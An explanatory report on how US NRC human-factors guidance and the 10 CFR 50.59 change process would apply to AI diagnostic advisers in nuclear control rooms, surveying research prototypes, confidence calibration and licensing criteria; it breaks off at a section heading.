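# How the NRC's human-factors review would apply to AI decision support in nuclear control rooms

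## What does a control-room crew do, and what would an AI adviser change?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors and the people who operate them. Part of its work concerns human factors engineering (HFE), which means designing equipment, procedures, training and staffing around what people can reliably do. The NRC's *Human Factors* page lists control-room layout, alarms, lighting, procedures, communication and training among the things that influence human performance and can affect safety. NRC staff review the human-system interface (HSI), meaning the alarms, displays and controls operators use to watch and run the plant. They also review the process a company used to design it.

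The NRC wrote its human-factors review guides for automation in general. An AI adviser is a specific kind of automation that suggests a diagnosis, a procedure or an action to operators but cannot operate equipment. It uses machine learning (software that derives its rules from example data) or a language model (software trained on text to produce text).

### The crew and its four tasks

Crews run a reactor around the clock, in shifts. For a plant with one operating unit, NRC rules require at least two reactor operators and two senior operators on site per shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed operator must be at the controls.

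Titles and duties vary by plant. Typically one reactor operator looks after the reactor and its cooling system while another handles the steam and turbine systems. A supervisor with a senior operator's license directs them, and in an emergency usually reads the procedure aloud step by step while the operators answer with readings and carry out the actions. A shift manager has overall responsibility. Other operators out in the plant work valves and breakers by hand when the control-room crew asks.

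The shift technical advisor has engineering training and stands back from the panels to check the crew's understanding of what is happening. In that role, the advisor makes recommendations but does not touch the controls. At many plants, a senior operator with an engineering degree also serves as the advisor.

Human-factors specialists divide the crew's work into four tasks, and a leak in a steam generator involves all of them. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, hot water under high pressure flows from the core through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators. A separate supply of water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube cracks, radioactive water leaks into that separate supply.

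*Monitoring and detection* comes first. The crew watches readings and responds to alarms, which the reactor vendor GE Vernova defines as audible or visible signals of a malfunction, deviation or other abnormal condition that needs a timely response. If a tube cracks, radiation readings on the steam side may rise, and the water level may start to fall in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure.

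*Situation assessment* means working out what is causing the plant's readings. A falling pressurizer level could also come from a leaking pipe, an open relief valve or cooling, since water shrinks as it cools. Radiation on the steam side points to a leaking steam generator tube, and a rising water level in one steam generator indicates which generator has the leak. A crew that does this well has situation awareness, meaning it perceives the plant's state, understands it and anticipates what the plant will do next.

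In *response planning* the crew decides what to do. Engineers have already written procedures for most nuclear responses, so planning mostly means choosing the right procedure, judging whether it fits and knowing when to switch to another. In *response implementation* the crew carries out the plan. It closes the valves that isolate the damaged steam generator, lowers the pressure in the reactor's cooling system to slow the leak, and checks that each action had its effect. In practice the tasks overlap, and the crew returns to the second task if a reading doesn't change as expected.

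### Alarm, abnormal and emergency procedures

Operators work from three kinds of procedure when something goes wrong. An alarm response procedure covers one alarm and lists the likely causes, the automatic actions that should have followed and the first checks to make. An abnormal procedure covers a transient (a disturbance that moves the plant away from steady operation, such as a pump trip or a leak) that the crew may be able to handle with the reactor still running. The crew follows emergency operating procedures after a reactor trip (the rapid insertion of the control rods) or after a safety system has started.

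Most abnormal procedures are event-based. Each is named for a fault, such as a steam generator tube leak or the loss of a feedwater pump, so the crew needs at least a provisional diagnosis before it knows which procedure to open. Emergency procedures once worked the same way, but a crew with the wrong diagnosis would follow the wrong instructions, and a combination of failures might match no title.

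Modern emergency procedures are mainly symptom-based. At Westinghouse-designed plants, the crew starts from the same procedure after every reactor trip, whatever caused it. The operators confirm that the automatic safety actions have happened, then check a fixed sequence of indications to determine which branch to follow, such as the one for a ruptured tube or a broken steam pipe. Meanwhile someone, often the shift technical advisor, monitors a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling. If one deteriorates, the crew turns to a procedure for restoring it, which they can follow without knowing the cause.

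Before a trip, the crew needs a diagnosis to choose among dozens of abnormal procedures, so a good suggestion from an AI adviser could save time. After a trip, the procedures lead the crew to a diagnosis through fixed steps, and an adviser would display the name of a fault before the crew had taken those steps. How crews respond when the adviser and the procedures disagree is a separate problem.

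### Three Mile Island and the origin of the rules

The symptom-based procedures, the shift technical advisor and the NRC's human-factors review all date from the aftermath of the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor tripped as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then failed to close, and coolant drained out through it.

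The control room had a light for that valve, but it showed the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position. When the signal to open stopped, the light went out, and the operators thought the valve had shut. They also saw the pressurizer level rising. They had been trained to fear overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that the core needed. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Over two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

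The crew could read its instruments and work its controls, but it had the wrong explanation for what was happening, and the panel helped to reinforce it. Investigators therefore closely examined the control room as well as the operators' actions. The NRC later required owners of existing plants to review their control rooms against human-factors criteria, install a display of the main safety readings and rewrite their emergency procedures. In 1981 it published the first version of NUREG-0700, its guide to interface design, for use in the control-room reviews.

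A regulation, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii), later called for control-room designs that reflect state-of-the-art human-factors principles. According to the NRC, its staff mainly use three documents to assess whether a design meets such rules: Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan (NUREG-0800), which covers the human-factors part of a safety review; NUREG-0711, on the design process; and NUREG-0700, on the interface itself. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), the fourth and current revision of NUREG-0700, came out in January. Separate legal tests determine whether these guides apply to a particular change at an existing plant.

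### An advisory screen as the example

The running example from here on is a hypothetical advisory screen in the control room of a pressurized-water reactor. Its software reads plant data, compares the pattern with faults it can recognize, and displays the most likely one with a confidence figure and a proposed procedure. For the cracked tube, the crew might see "tube leak, steam generator B, 87%" and the number of the abnormal procedure for tube leaks. The software cannot control any pump or valve. Operators can ignore the suggestion if they doubt it, and if they accept it, they still have to open the procedure and carry it out.

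Such a screen falls between two kinds of equipment that control rooms already have. A passive display, like the safety-reading display added after Three Mile Island, gathers information for the crew to interpret. The automatic trip system acts without the crew, dropping the control rods when a measurement crosses a preset limit.

| | Monitoring and detection | Situation assessment | Response planning | Response implementation |
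|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Machine gathers readings, crew watches them | Crew | Crew, using written procedures | Crew |
| Example adviser | Machine and crew | Machine proposes a fault, crew decides | Machine proposes a procedure, crew decides | Crew |
| Automatic trip | Machine | Machine, by fixed limits | Designers, in advance | Machine |

Engineers call this scale the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. Nuclear engineers generally use "automation" broadly enough that it can include a screen without controls. GE Vernova, for example, counts fault detection, situation assessment, diagnosis and response planning as automation, and says that automation usually moves the operator into a supervisory role. The NRC's guidelines have a category called the computerized operator support system for software that helps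 operators monitor, diagnose or plan a response, and the example adviser would fit that description.

An AI adviser would mostly change the second task. Operators now work out an explanation from the readings, whereas with the adviser they would be given one and have to check it. That could help a great deal when the signs are faint or the crew has fixed on the wrong theory. But people sometimes rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, a tendency called automation bias, and so accept its errors. An operator who has only confirmed a diagnosis may also understand the plant less well than one who worked it out, which would matter if the plant later did something unexpected.

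At Three Mile Island, the pipe downstream of the stuck relief valve was hot, which was evidence of a leak, but the operators discounted it because the valve had been leaking before the accident. An AI adviser that gave due weight to that temperature might have displayed "relief valve open" within minutes, but one that took the electrical signal as proof of the valve's position would have repeated the crew's mistake and displayed a confidence percentage with it.

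Like an AI adviser, the shift technical advisor advises the crew without operating the controls. The supervisor can ask the advisor to explain a recommendation, hear hesitation in the answer, and judge it in light of months of working together. An AI's confidence figure gives the supervisor much less information, unless the designers also show the evidence behind it.

### AI at US plants in late 2026

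Most US plants have taken up some form of AI, chiefly for paperwork. In October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly the whole fleet of 94 reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces much of the article, including its statement that the language models from the two main suppliers it discusses "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Acceptance is a loose measure of use, since a plant can accept a tool that few of its staff open.

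One of those suppliers is Atomic Canyon, a California startup. It developed the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with major industry groups, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), and launched it in August. One part of NIVA uses regulatory guides and industry standards to answer plain-language questions, and another finds records of how plants dealt with earlier problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Early adopters in a six-month pilot included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant and aims to begin a pilot before the end of 2026.

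Atomic Canyon's earlier product has been at the Diablo Canyon plant in California since a commercial installation announced in November 2024. It was only meant to help staff search databases, records and procedures, which Maureen Zawalick, an executive at the plant, told The Markup took them about 15,000 hours a year (*For the first time artificial intelligence is being used*, 2025). She called the software a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". The startup's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant at that point.

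Some companies build their own tools. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes applications that employees of the operator Southern Nuclear developed for maintenance, operations, safety and performance work, with thousands of documented uses. Nuclearn, the other supplier in the *Spectrum* article, sells software that helps plants search their records and prepare government filings faster. It also sells a product for the corrective action program, the system in which plant staff report, rank and track defects, from a cracked sidewalk to a faulty reactor component.

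One newer AI product does more than handle documents. In July Nuclearn (2026) announced Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms in real time. The company said that several plants were already using it and had seen "significant improvements" in response time, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it published no figures. It presented engineers as the users and did not mention control-room crews. Still, software that reads live plant data and helps diagnose a fault already does part of what the example adviser would do. The adviser would also show the result to the operators and attach a procedure to it.

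Researchers have come closer to that. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes PRO-AID, an Argonne National Laboratory tool that identifies faults using plant data and physics-based models, then uses a language model to explain them to operators. PRO-AID had not reached a commercial nuclear plant by April 2025, according to a press article quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* That information is now a year and a half old.

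The clearest sign of commercial interest in the control room itself is an agreement between Nuclearn and GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear operators. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported the agreement on 6 October 2026. GSE will add AI to its simulators for instructors. Nuclearn plans to use simulator access and data to build several new capabilities, including "AI-assisted operator decision support". Halldale reported no launch date or first customer.

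## How do AI advisers for diagnosis and procedures work?

An AI adviser has to identify a fault from a stream of plant readings and then find the procedure for it. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of job into preparing the inputs, processing them and turning the result into a usable output. Developers have based the processing step on physical laws, on patterns in simulated faults, and on language models or maps of the control room's screens. They have published a good deal about the software but very little about licensed operators using it.

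### Diagnosis from physical laws

Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, built a prototype called COSS, short for computerized operator support system, the general name for such software. Thomas, Boring and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* that the idea was already decades old. In 1982, the Electric Power Research Institute and Westinghouse had proposed 14 computer functions for managing disturbances, including finding the cause and choosing the best corrective action, but computers at the time could barely handle them.

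COSS covers one part of a pressurized-water reactor, the chemical and volume control system, which draws off some of the coolant, cleans it and pumps it back. One of its two demonstration scenarios is a coolant leak outside the containment building, which would force the crew to trip the reactor unless they stopped it very quickly. The full design has six steps:

1. The software looks for small departures from normal readings, ideally before any of them is large enough to set off an alarm.
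2. It compares related readings to check whether the fault is real or a sensor has failed.
3. It works out which component fault would explain the readings that passed the check.
4. It looks up the fault in a table of validated responses and opens the matching procedure. The operator must independently verify that it is the right one.
5. It tracks whether the crew's actions are bringing the readings back to normal.
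6. It lists the procedures for restoring the plant, such as refilling a tank that the leak has drained.

Unlike the example adviser, COSS has working controls in its on-screen procedures, so an operator can command the software to run a sequence of steps and can interrupt it at any point.

For the third step, Thomas and colleagues planned to use PRODIAG, a program from Argonne National Laboratory. PRODIAG classifies each reading as increasing, decreasing or unchanging, and treats components as sources or sinks of mass, energy or momentum. If the flow into a section of pipe holds steady while the flow out of it falls, water is probably escaping in between, and the program uses the piping diagram to find components that could be losing it. Because its rules come from physics, the program needs no list of possible faults and can locate a fault that nobody anticipated. This part of COSS therefore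 doesn't use machine learning, although the sensor-checking program fits a model to plant data.

The same principle works with numbers. Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, compare measured values with those that conservation laws predict. For a block of equipment with one inlet and one outlet, and a flow meter at each, they calculate

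*r* = *w*(in) − *w*(out)

where *w* is the mass flow rate. In steady operation *r* should stay close to zero. A leak makes it positive, but so does an outlet meter that reads low. The software separates these explanations by calculating other differences, such as the pressure loss across the same equipment, and finding the fault that accounts for all of them. Where a sensor is missing, it can sometimes calculate the value from neighboring readings.

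Argonne tested PRODIAG on faults from the training simulator for the Braidwood plant in Illinois. According to *PRODIAG*, published in 1999, the program correctly identified 37 of 39 disturbances in the chemical and volume control system within 40 seconds, and did not identify the other two. In a second test, on a cooling-water system, the testers did not know in advance which component faults the simulator could produce. PRODIAG identified all 14 faults within 30 seconds. Some correct answers narrowed down the fault more than others.

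Nguyen and colleagues also applied their method to data from a working plant's high-pressure feedwater system, which heats water on its way to the steam generators. Just after a plant startup, the software pointed to faults in two feedwater heaters. The researchers made this diagnosis blind, and the plant later confirmed it. This is only one case, and the method targets slow wear that matters to maintenance staff, while a control-room crew may have only minutes to respond. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML High-Pressure Feedwater System* reports that the sensors installed at the plant limit which faults the software can tell apart.

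The 2013 version of COSS displayed whichever fault the simulator sent it, which was the one the instructor had triggered. It had no diagnostic engine. *Computerized operator support system* describes a later version that included a model based on enthalpy (roughly, the heat energy the coolant carries) to detect and diagnose component faults.

Licensed operators have used COSS, though only on a simulator. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* (Vilim, Grelle and colleagues, 2017) describes tests with two licensed crews in August 2016. Each three-person crew handled variations of one fault with conventional boards, with ordinary digital displays and with COSS. By then the planned engine for COSS was PRO-AID, Argonne's newer diagnostic tool, and the display behaved as if PRO-AID were running behind it. Two crews are too few for meaningful performance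 statistics, so the researchers collected comments. The operators liked having live readings inside the procedure steps and wanted to see how the software had reached its diagnosis. Their comments are useful for evaluating the display but provide little evidence of how accurate the diagnoses would be in a plant.

### A classifier trained on simulated faults

A classifier assigns a set of readings to one of several named faults. Developers train it on examples, but serious faults are rare, and Nguyen and colleagues note that records of startups and normal operation are often not rich enough for training. Developers therefore use simulators. To teach a classifier about tube leaks, they would simulate leaks of different sizes at different power levels, record the readings and label every run "tube leak". They would do the same for the other faults. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers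 until its answers match the labels, and the developers then test it on runs they left out of the training.

In operation the classifier takes in the latest readings and calculates a raw score, *z*, for each fault it knows. A common formula turns these scores into percentages:

*p*(fault *i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)) / [exp(*z*(1)) + exp(*z*(2)) + ... + exp(*z*(*n*))]

The "87%" on the example screen could come from a calculation like this. The percentages for the *n* faults on the list always add up to 100, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these" unless the developers include that as a category.

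*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier from the team's earlier work. The classifier is a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network suited to readings that change over time. The team trained it on seven operating scenarios from a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled plant with two reactors, and it identified the initial fault with 100% accuracy. However, the faults were simulated and there were only seven scenarios, whereas a crew at a US plant chooses among dozens of abnormal procedures. The paper does not mention licensed operators using the classifier.

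A high score also does not determine what the crew should see. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) addresses that problem for the central decision in the running example, whether to enter an abnormal procedure and which one. Cho and Lee presented the design in July at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment.

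The display uses live instrument data. A yellow panel shows the leading diagnosis as a procedure number and the name of the plant state, and another panel shows the time remaining before a reactor trip. A plant diagram colors the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and a table marks each of the procedure's entry conditions as true or false. If the software detects a possible instrument fault, it displays a notice. A button opens the procedure.

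For a tube leak, the entry-condition table would let the supervisor compare the suggestion with the procedure's criteria, which is more useful than a percentage alone. Cho and Lee also want operators to compare several candidate diagnoses, but their screen hides the other candidates and all the confidence figures until someone selects the leading result. A hurried crew might therefore see only one answer. They report no accuracy figures and have not yet tested the display with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

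### Language models and maps of the screens

Once the crew knows the fault, it has to find the right instructions and readings. AutoGraph, a system described by Xiao and colleagues, handles this step. It stores the buttons, menus and readings on the control room's screens in a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked items. Each item has a name and position, and the links show which screen contains it.

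The researchers logged where people clicked, then built the graph by hand. Given a written step, such as checking that a certain pressure is 13.86 megapascals, AutoGraph finds the reading in the graph, works out which menus lead to it, and clicks through them. It isn't trained on plant faults, so the diagnosis has to come from elsewhere. It also operates the interface itself, which is more than an AI adviser may do.

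Xiao and colleagues compared AutoGraph with six graduate students on the HTR-PM simulator. No licensed operators took part. The five tasks contained 29 checks, all of which involved reading a value, and AutoGraph finished every task faster. The students had a reason to hurry because the fastest would win a reward, but they also had to circle each step on paper before doing it and mark it afterwards. AutoGraph's speed at finding numbers is therefore plausible, but the experiment did not test opening valves or coping with a plant that is changing. The paper also reports 100% accuracy in detecting steps that need several actions. AutoGraph defines these as steps whose path contains several actions, so the result follows almost automatically from the definition.

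AROMA-GPT (Advanced Reactor Operation and Monitoring Assistant using Generative Pre-trained Transformer), from Texas A&M University, is built around a language model already trained on general text. The university's *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026) describes how the model is connected to a digital twin (a simulation that keeps in step with the state of a system), specialized software tools and a store of nuclear documents. When someone asks a question, the software finds relevant passages and supplies them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval. The system then explains what the reactor is doing and suggests a next step, and a person decides what to do.

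Many of the advanced reactors AROMA-GPT is meant for do not exist yet, so the twin also serves as the test plant. The university's announcement gives no accuracy figure and mentions no trial with licensed operators. It describes the tool as advisory, but Texas A&M University's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026), published two months earlier, described it as an agent for "supervising and controlling" advanced reactors. A reviewer would need to know whether the tool only advises operators or also controls the reactor.

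*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a similar laboratory system. Its software collects temperatures, pressures, flows and electrical readings from a test loop, adds the digital twin's predictions, and puts both into a standard template. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes an analysis comparing the two. If the twin predicts a steady flow and the meter shows a falling one, the model receives both values and does not have to infer normal behavior from its general training.

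| System | Inputs | Training data | Output | Reported accuracy | Licensed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSS, with PRODIAG planned for diagnosis | Sensor readings, piping diagram | None for the physical rules | Fault and procedure | PRODIAG alone: 37 of 39 and 14 of 14 simulated faults | Two crews, on a simulator |
| HTR-PM classifier | Simulated plant readings | Seven simulator scenarios | Name of the initial fault | 100% | None reported |
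| Cho and Lee's display | Live plant readings | Not specified | Candidate faults, reasons, procedure | None reported | Tests planned |
| AutoGraph | Procedure text, map of screens | None; hand-built map | Clicks that lead to a reading | Faster than six students | None |
| AROMA-GPT | Digital twin, documents, questions | General text, before adaptation | Explanation and suggested steps | None in the announcement | None reported |

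### How the diagnosis can go wrong

A classifier can encounter a fault that was not in its training data. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) explains that most deep-learning methods assume every case belongs to a known class, so they often assign unknown faults to known ones "with overconfidence". If the example adviser had learned about tube leaks and stuck relief valves, but never both at once, it might respond to the combination by displaying "tube leak, 87%" and omitting the open valve. The same paper proposes open-set recognition, which adds a separate test for whether the readings resemble anything in the training data. If they don't, the system reports an unknown fault. The crew gets no procedure from that report, but they at least know they need to diagnose the fault themselves.

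Even a familiar fault can look different in a real plant, because simulators model idealized equipment, while a plant decades old has worn valves, noisy instruments and a history of repairs. At Three Mile Island, where the relief valve leaked, a classifier trained on a simulator with a tight valve might have reported a fault every day. One retrained to ignore the heat from the leak might have missed the valve sticking open. Cho and Lee list these differences between simulators and plants among the barriers to using AI diagnosis, but don't estimate how much they reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues add that purely data-driven methods tend to produce more false detections when operating conditions change.

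Failed sensors can mislead any of these designs. If the radiation monitor on the steam side is stuck at a normal value, the adviser would diagnose a tube leak as a leak somewhere else. The crew, looking at the same monitor, may draw the same conclusion, and their agreement would seem to confirm the diagnosis. To guard against this, COSS checks the sensors before diagnosing anything, and Cho and Lee's display shows the result of a similar check. These checks need other readings that should change along with the suspect one, and an older plant with few instruments may not have any.

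Language models can also produce fluent but unsupported text. A model may state a pressure limit that appears in no procedure, or leave out a condition that makes a step safe. Retrieval reduces the risk by supplying real documents, but the software can still retrieve an outdated revision or the procedure for the plant's other unit, and the model can summarize the right document badly. An operator can't detect these errors from the quality of the writing, because an invented sentence reads as smoothly as the rest.

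PRO-AID's developers told Enlit World that limiting the language model to explaining faults acts to eliminate hallucinations, or invented statements. The restriction should stop the model from naming a fault that PRO-AID did not find. The developers would still have to test whether every sentence of the explanation is correct.

Other designs check the language model's proposed actions before they are carried out. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for process plants that checks every action against formal rules or in a simulation. *NuHF Claw* (2026) similarly argues that giving an agent unrestricted authority in a nuclear control room would violate defense in depth, the practice of layering protections so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. It proposes safety gates on the agent's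 recommendations, combined with a running estimate of the operator's mental state. Such checks can reject an unsafe action, but an action can be safe in itself and still address the wrong fault. For an adviser that only suggests procedures, a simpler precaution is to show the approved text word for word. COSS did this, drawing its recommendations solely from existing procedures.

### What a confidence figure means

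A confidence figure is well calibrated if it matches how often the adviser is right. Of the diagnoses displayed at 87%, about 87 in 100 should be correct. If only 60 are, the adviser is overconfident, even if it ranks the possible faults well. Checking calibration takes many cases, and for rare faults nearly all of them have to come from a simulator.

Developers want plenty of examples of every fault, so their training data may include as many simulated ruptures as minor disturbances. Ruptures are far rarer in a real plant, so a rupture warning there is more likely to be a false alarm than it would be in the simulated data.

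*Illustration, with invented numbers.* A tube rupture is a break so large that coolant escapes faster than the normal pumps can replace it. Suppose 1 disturbance in 1,000 is a rupture. The adviser catches 99% of ruptures, and it wrongly displays a rupture warning for 1% of all other disturbances. Over 100,000 disturbances, the results would be:

| | Rupture warning | No rupture warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
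| Tube rupture | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other disturbance | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 warnings, 99 are true, or about 9%, even though the adviser is right about 99% of the time. Other disturbances are so much more common than ruptures that even a small error rate produces many more false warnings than true ones.

If the developers had tested the same adviser on equal numbers of ruptures and other disturbances, 99% of its warnings would have been true. A confidence figure based on that test would be far too high in the plant, even if every sensor worked and the simulator were perfect. Developers can correct for this if they know roughly how common each fault is, but the frequencies of rare faults are uncertain.

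The warning still raises the chance of a rupture from 0.1% to 9%, which is reason enough to look at the radiation readings at once. For half of the warnings to be true, the developers would have to cut the false-warning rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The crew could achieve the same with a follow-up check that ruled out nine in ten false warnings and no real ruptures, provided the check used evidence that the adviser had not already counted.

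Designers of airliner collision-warning systems have faced a similar problem. Thomas and colleagues describe extensive studies to reduce unnecessary alerts. Designers recognized that too many would undermine flight crews' trust in the system.

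## When would the NRC review an AI adviser in an existing control room?

The NRC might not review an AI adviser before a plant's operators start using it. A licensee, the company that holds a reactor's operating license, may make many changes without NRC approval after checking each one against the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. If a change meets any of those criteria or alters the technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the license, the licensee needs a license amendment, which requires the NRC's prior approval. The criteria are used to assess the changed plant against its existing safety analysis, not the quality of the software, so an accurate adviser could need an amendment even if one with a poor false-alarm rate did not.

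### What binds an older control room

The control-room reviews that followed Three Mile Island were a one-time exercise. The NRC set out the requirements in Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737 in December 1982. Each owner assembled a team that listed operators' emergency tasks, checked whether the panels had the readings and controls for each task, and surveyed the room against human-factors criteria. The team recorded every departure as a human engineering discrepancy, chose which ones to correct, and checked that the corrections caused no new problems. Owners may still have commitments from that period, but the reviews did not require them to submit every later control-room change to the NRC.

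The regulation on state-of-the-art human factors, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii), applies to only some plants. The NRC adopted it in 1982 for a short list of pending construction and manufacturing applications, and none of those plants ever operated. It later applied the requirement to new designs and combined licenses under Part 52, the framework used for the newest US reactors. An older plant with a Part 50 license would not normally become subject to the requirement just by adding a screen.

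Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan covers new plants, modifications to existing control rooms and changes to important human actions, meaning operator actions that the plant's risk or safety analysis depends on. The staff use it when they have an application to review. For an existing plant, 10 CFR 50.59 usually determines whether the licensee must submit one.

### Screening the example adviser

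Before a full 50.59 evaluation, the licensee does a shorter step called screening. It asks whether the change could harm a design function described in its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it withstands accidents. The procedures described in that report include assumed operator actions and response times, according to the rule's text as of 9 July 2026 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). A display with no controls can therefore still affect something the rule covers.

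The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade group, wrote the detailed method for digital equipment, *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), known as Appendix D to NEI 96-07. It covers safety-related and non-safety equipment, including software, data displays and interfaces. The NRC endorsed the May 2020 version, with clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.187, *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2021). Licensees may use another method if they can justify it.

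Under the older, main part of NEI 96-07, every interface change required a full evaluation, but the NRC now accepts that some changes do not need one. Under Appendix D, the licensee identifies which of the four operator tasks the change involves, then judges whether it makes any of them harder. New software or a touch screen does not by itself count as adverse. Signs of an adverse effect include a longer response time, more difficulty evaluating conditions, a greater chance of operating equipment wrongly, and new ways to fail.

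The example adviser involves monitoring, situation assessment and response planning. A licensee would probably find that it could fail in a new way, since no screen in the old control room could display the wrong fault with "87%" beside it. But that finding would require a full evaluation only if the new failure could affect a design function in the safety analysis report.

In two examples in Appendix D, a licensee replaces the switches and meters of a safety system with flat panels. The first design keeps the same information in the same arrangement, and the Nuclear Energy Institute finds no adverse effect. The second lets operators rearrange the display and leave out readings, which is adverse because the safety analysis report describes the indications as continuously available. By the same reasoning, an adviser on a separate monitor is more likely to screen out than one that covers existing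 readings.

Response time is the other likely obstacle, because the NRC clarified that an increase will generally count as adverse. An increase can screen out if the safety analysis report specifies a response time and the new one does not exceed it, but a human-factors evaluation alone cannot justify screening it out.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the report allows the crew 30 minutes to isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. On the simulator, crews take 20 minutes without the adviser, 17 when it is right and 26 when it first displays the wrong fault. Wrong advice adds six minutes, but crews still finish in time, so the licensee could argue that the effect is not adverse. It could not argue this if they took 34 minutes. A test that included only correct advice would have missed the delay.

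Applying this guidance to AI extends it beyond its own examples. The three interface examples in Appendix D replace knobs, switches and meters with digital controls, and none adds automated diagnosis.

### Which facts would require an amendment?

An adverse screening result leads to an evaluation against eight criteria. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

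1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analyzed;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analyzed accident;
4. do the same for the consequences of an equipment malfunction;
5. make possible a different type of accident;
6. make possible an equipment malfunction with a different result;
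7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from an analysis method used in the safety analysis report.

For the first criterion, the Nuclear Energy Institute tells licensees to consider both equipment failures and events that people cause. An AI adviser that led an operator to stop a working feedwater pump could cause a transient. Numerical accident frequencies are usually unavailable, so the licensee bases its case on engineering judgment.

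Delay matters most under the third criterion. During a tube rupture, radioactive steam can escape until the crew isolates the steam generator. NEI 96-07 treats an increase in the calculated dose as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the margin between the current dose and the regulatory limit, and the new dose stays within the NRC's review guideline for that accident. If the limit were 100 units and the current dose 40, the dose could rise by up to 6 units, provided the total stayed within the guideline. A delay that raised the dose to 50 would require an amendment.

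The sixth criterion includes a check on the assumptions behind the safety analysis, such as the assumption that the emergency cooling system will work. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back that cooling because they had misdiagnosed the accident. If an adviser's wrong diagnosis could lead a crew to shut off both halves of a redundant safety system, the licensee would need to show why the crew's other checks would prevent it. Appendix D deals mainly with software failures that disable equipment directly, so applying it to a failure that acts by misleading the crew is again an inference.

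The eighth criterion would probably not apply. It concerns the computer models used in the safety analysis, and the Nuclear Energy Institute treats those as separate from software installed in the plant.

Licensees can support some of these judgments with a qualitative assessment of how likely the software is to fail. The assessment considers the design, the quality of the development process and experience with the product in service. Thorough testing can partly make up for a lack of such experience if the licensee also accounts for untested states. Those states are difficult to account for with a classifier that may assign an unfamiliar fault to a familiar class. A language model is even harder to test if it words the same answer differently each time.

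| Feature of the installation | Favors a change by the licensee alone | Could lead to an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing readings | All stay visible in the same place | The adviser replaces or hides readings described in the safety analysis report |
| Response time | Within the specified time, even after wrong advice | Beyond that time, with a larger calculated release |
| Wrong advice | Procedure checks catch it before a harmful action | It could lead the crew to disable needed safety equipment |
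| Data connection | One-way feed to a separate computer | Shared hardware whose failure affects safety displays or controls |
| Safety analysis | Takes no credit for the adviser | Depends on the adviser to meet an assumed time |
| Technical specifications | Unchanged | Any change requires an amendment |

Only the feature in the last row requires an amendment by itself. The other features in the right-hand column require one only if they lead to one of the eight results above.

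If no amendment is needed, the licensee keeps a written evaluation explaining why, and for a change to the plant itself, it keeps that record until the license ends. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of such changes and a summary of each evaluation. A change that screened out does not normally appear in that report, so the NRC might learn of the adviser only through an inspection or from the plant's staff.

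Under earlier guidance for digital changes, NRC inspectors found inconsistent engineering evaluations and problems in how some licensees had documented their answers to the criteria. Inspectors can require corrections, but by then the crew may have been using the equipment for months.

Precedents are hard to find because a plant that screened out an AI adviser might have left no public document about it, and a two-line summary in a periodic report might not include the term "AI". An amendment would be easier to trace, because the application and the NRC's safety evaluation are normally public. Plants could therefore have installed AI advisers even if there are no public amendments for them.

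### How deep would the review go?

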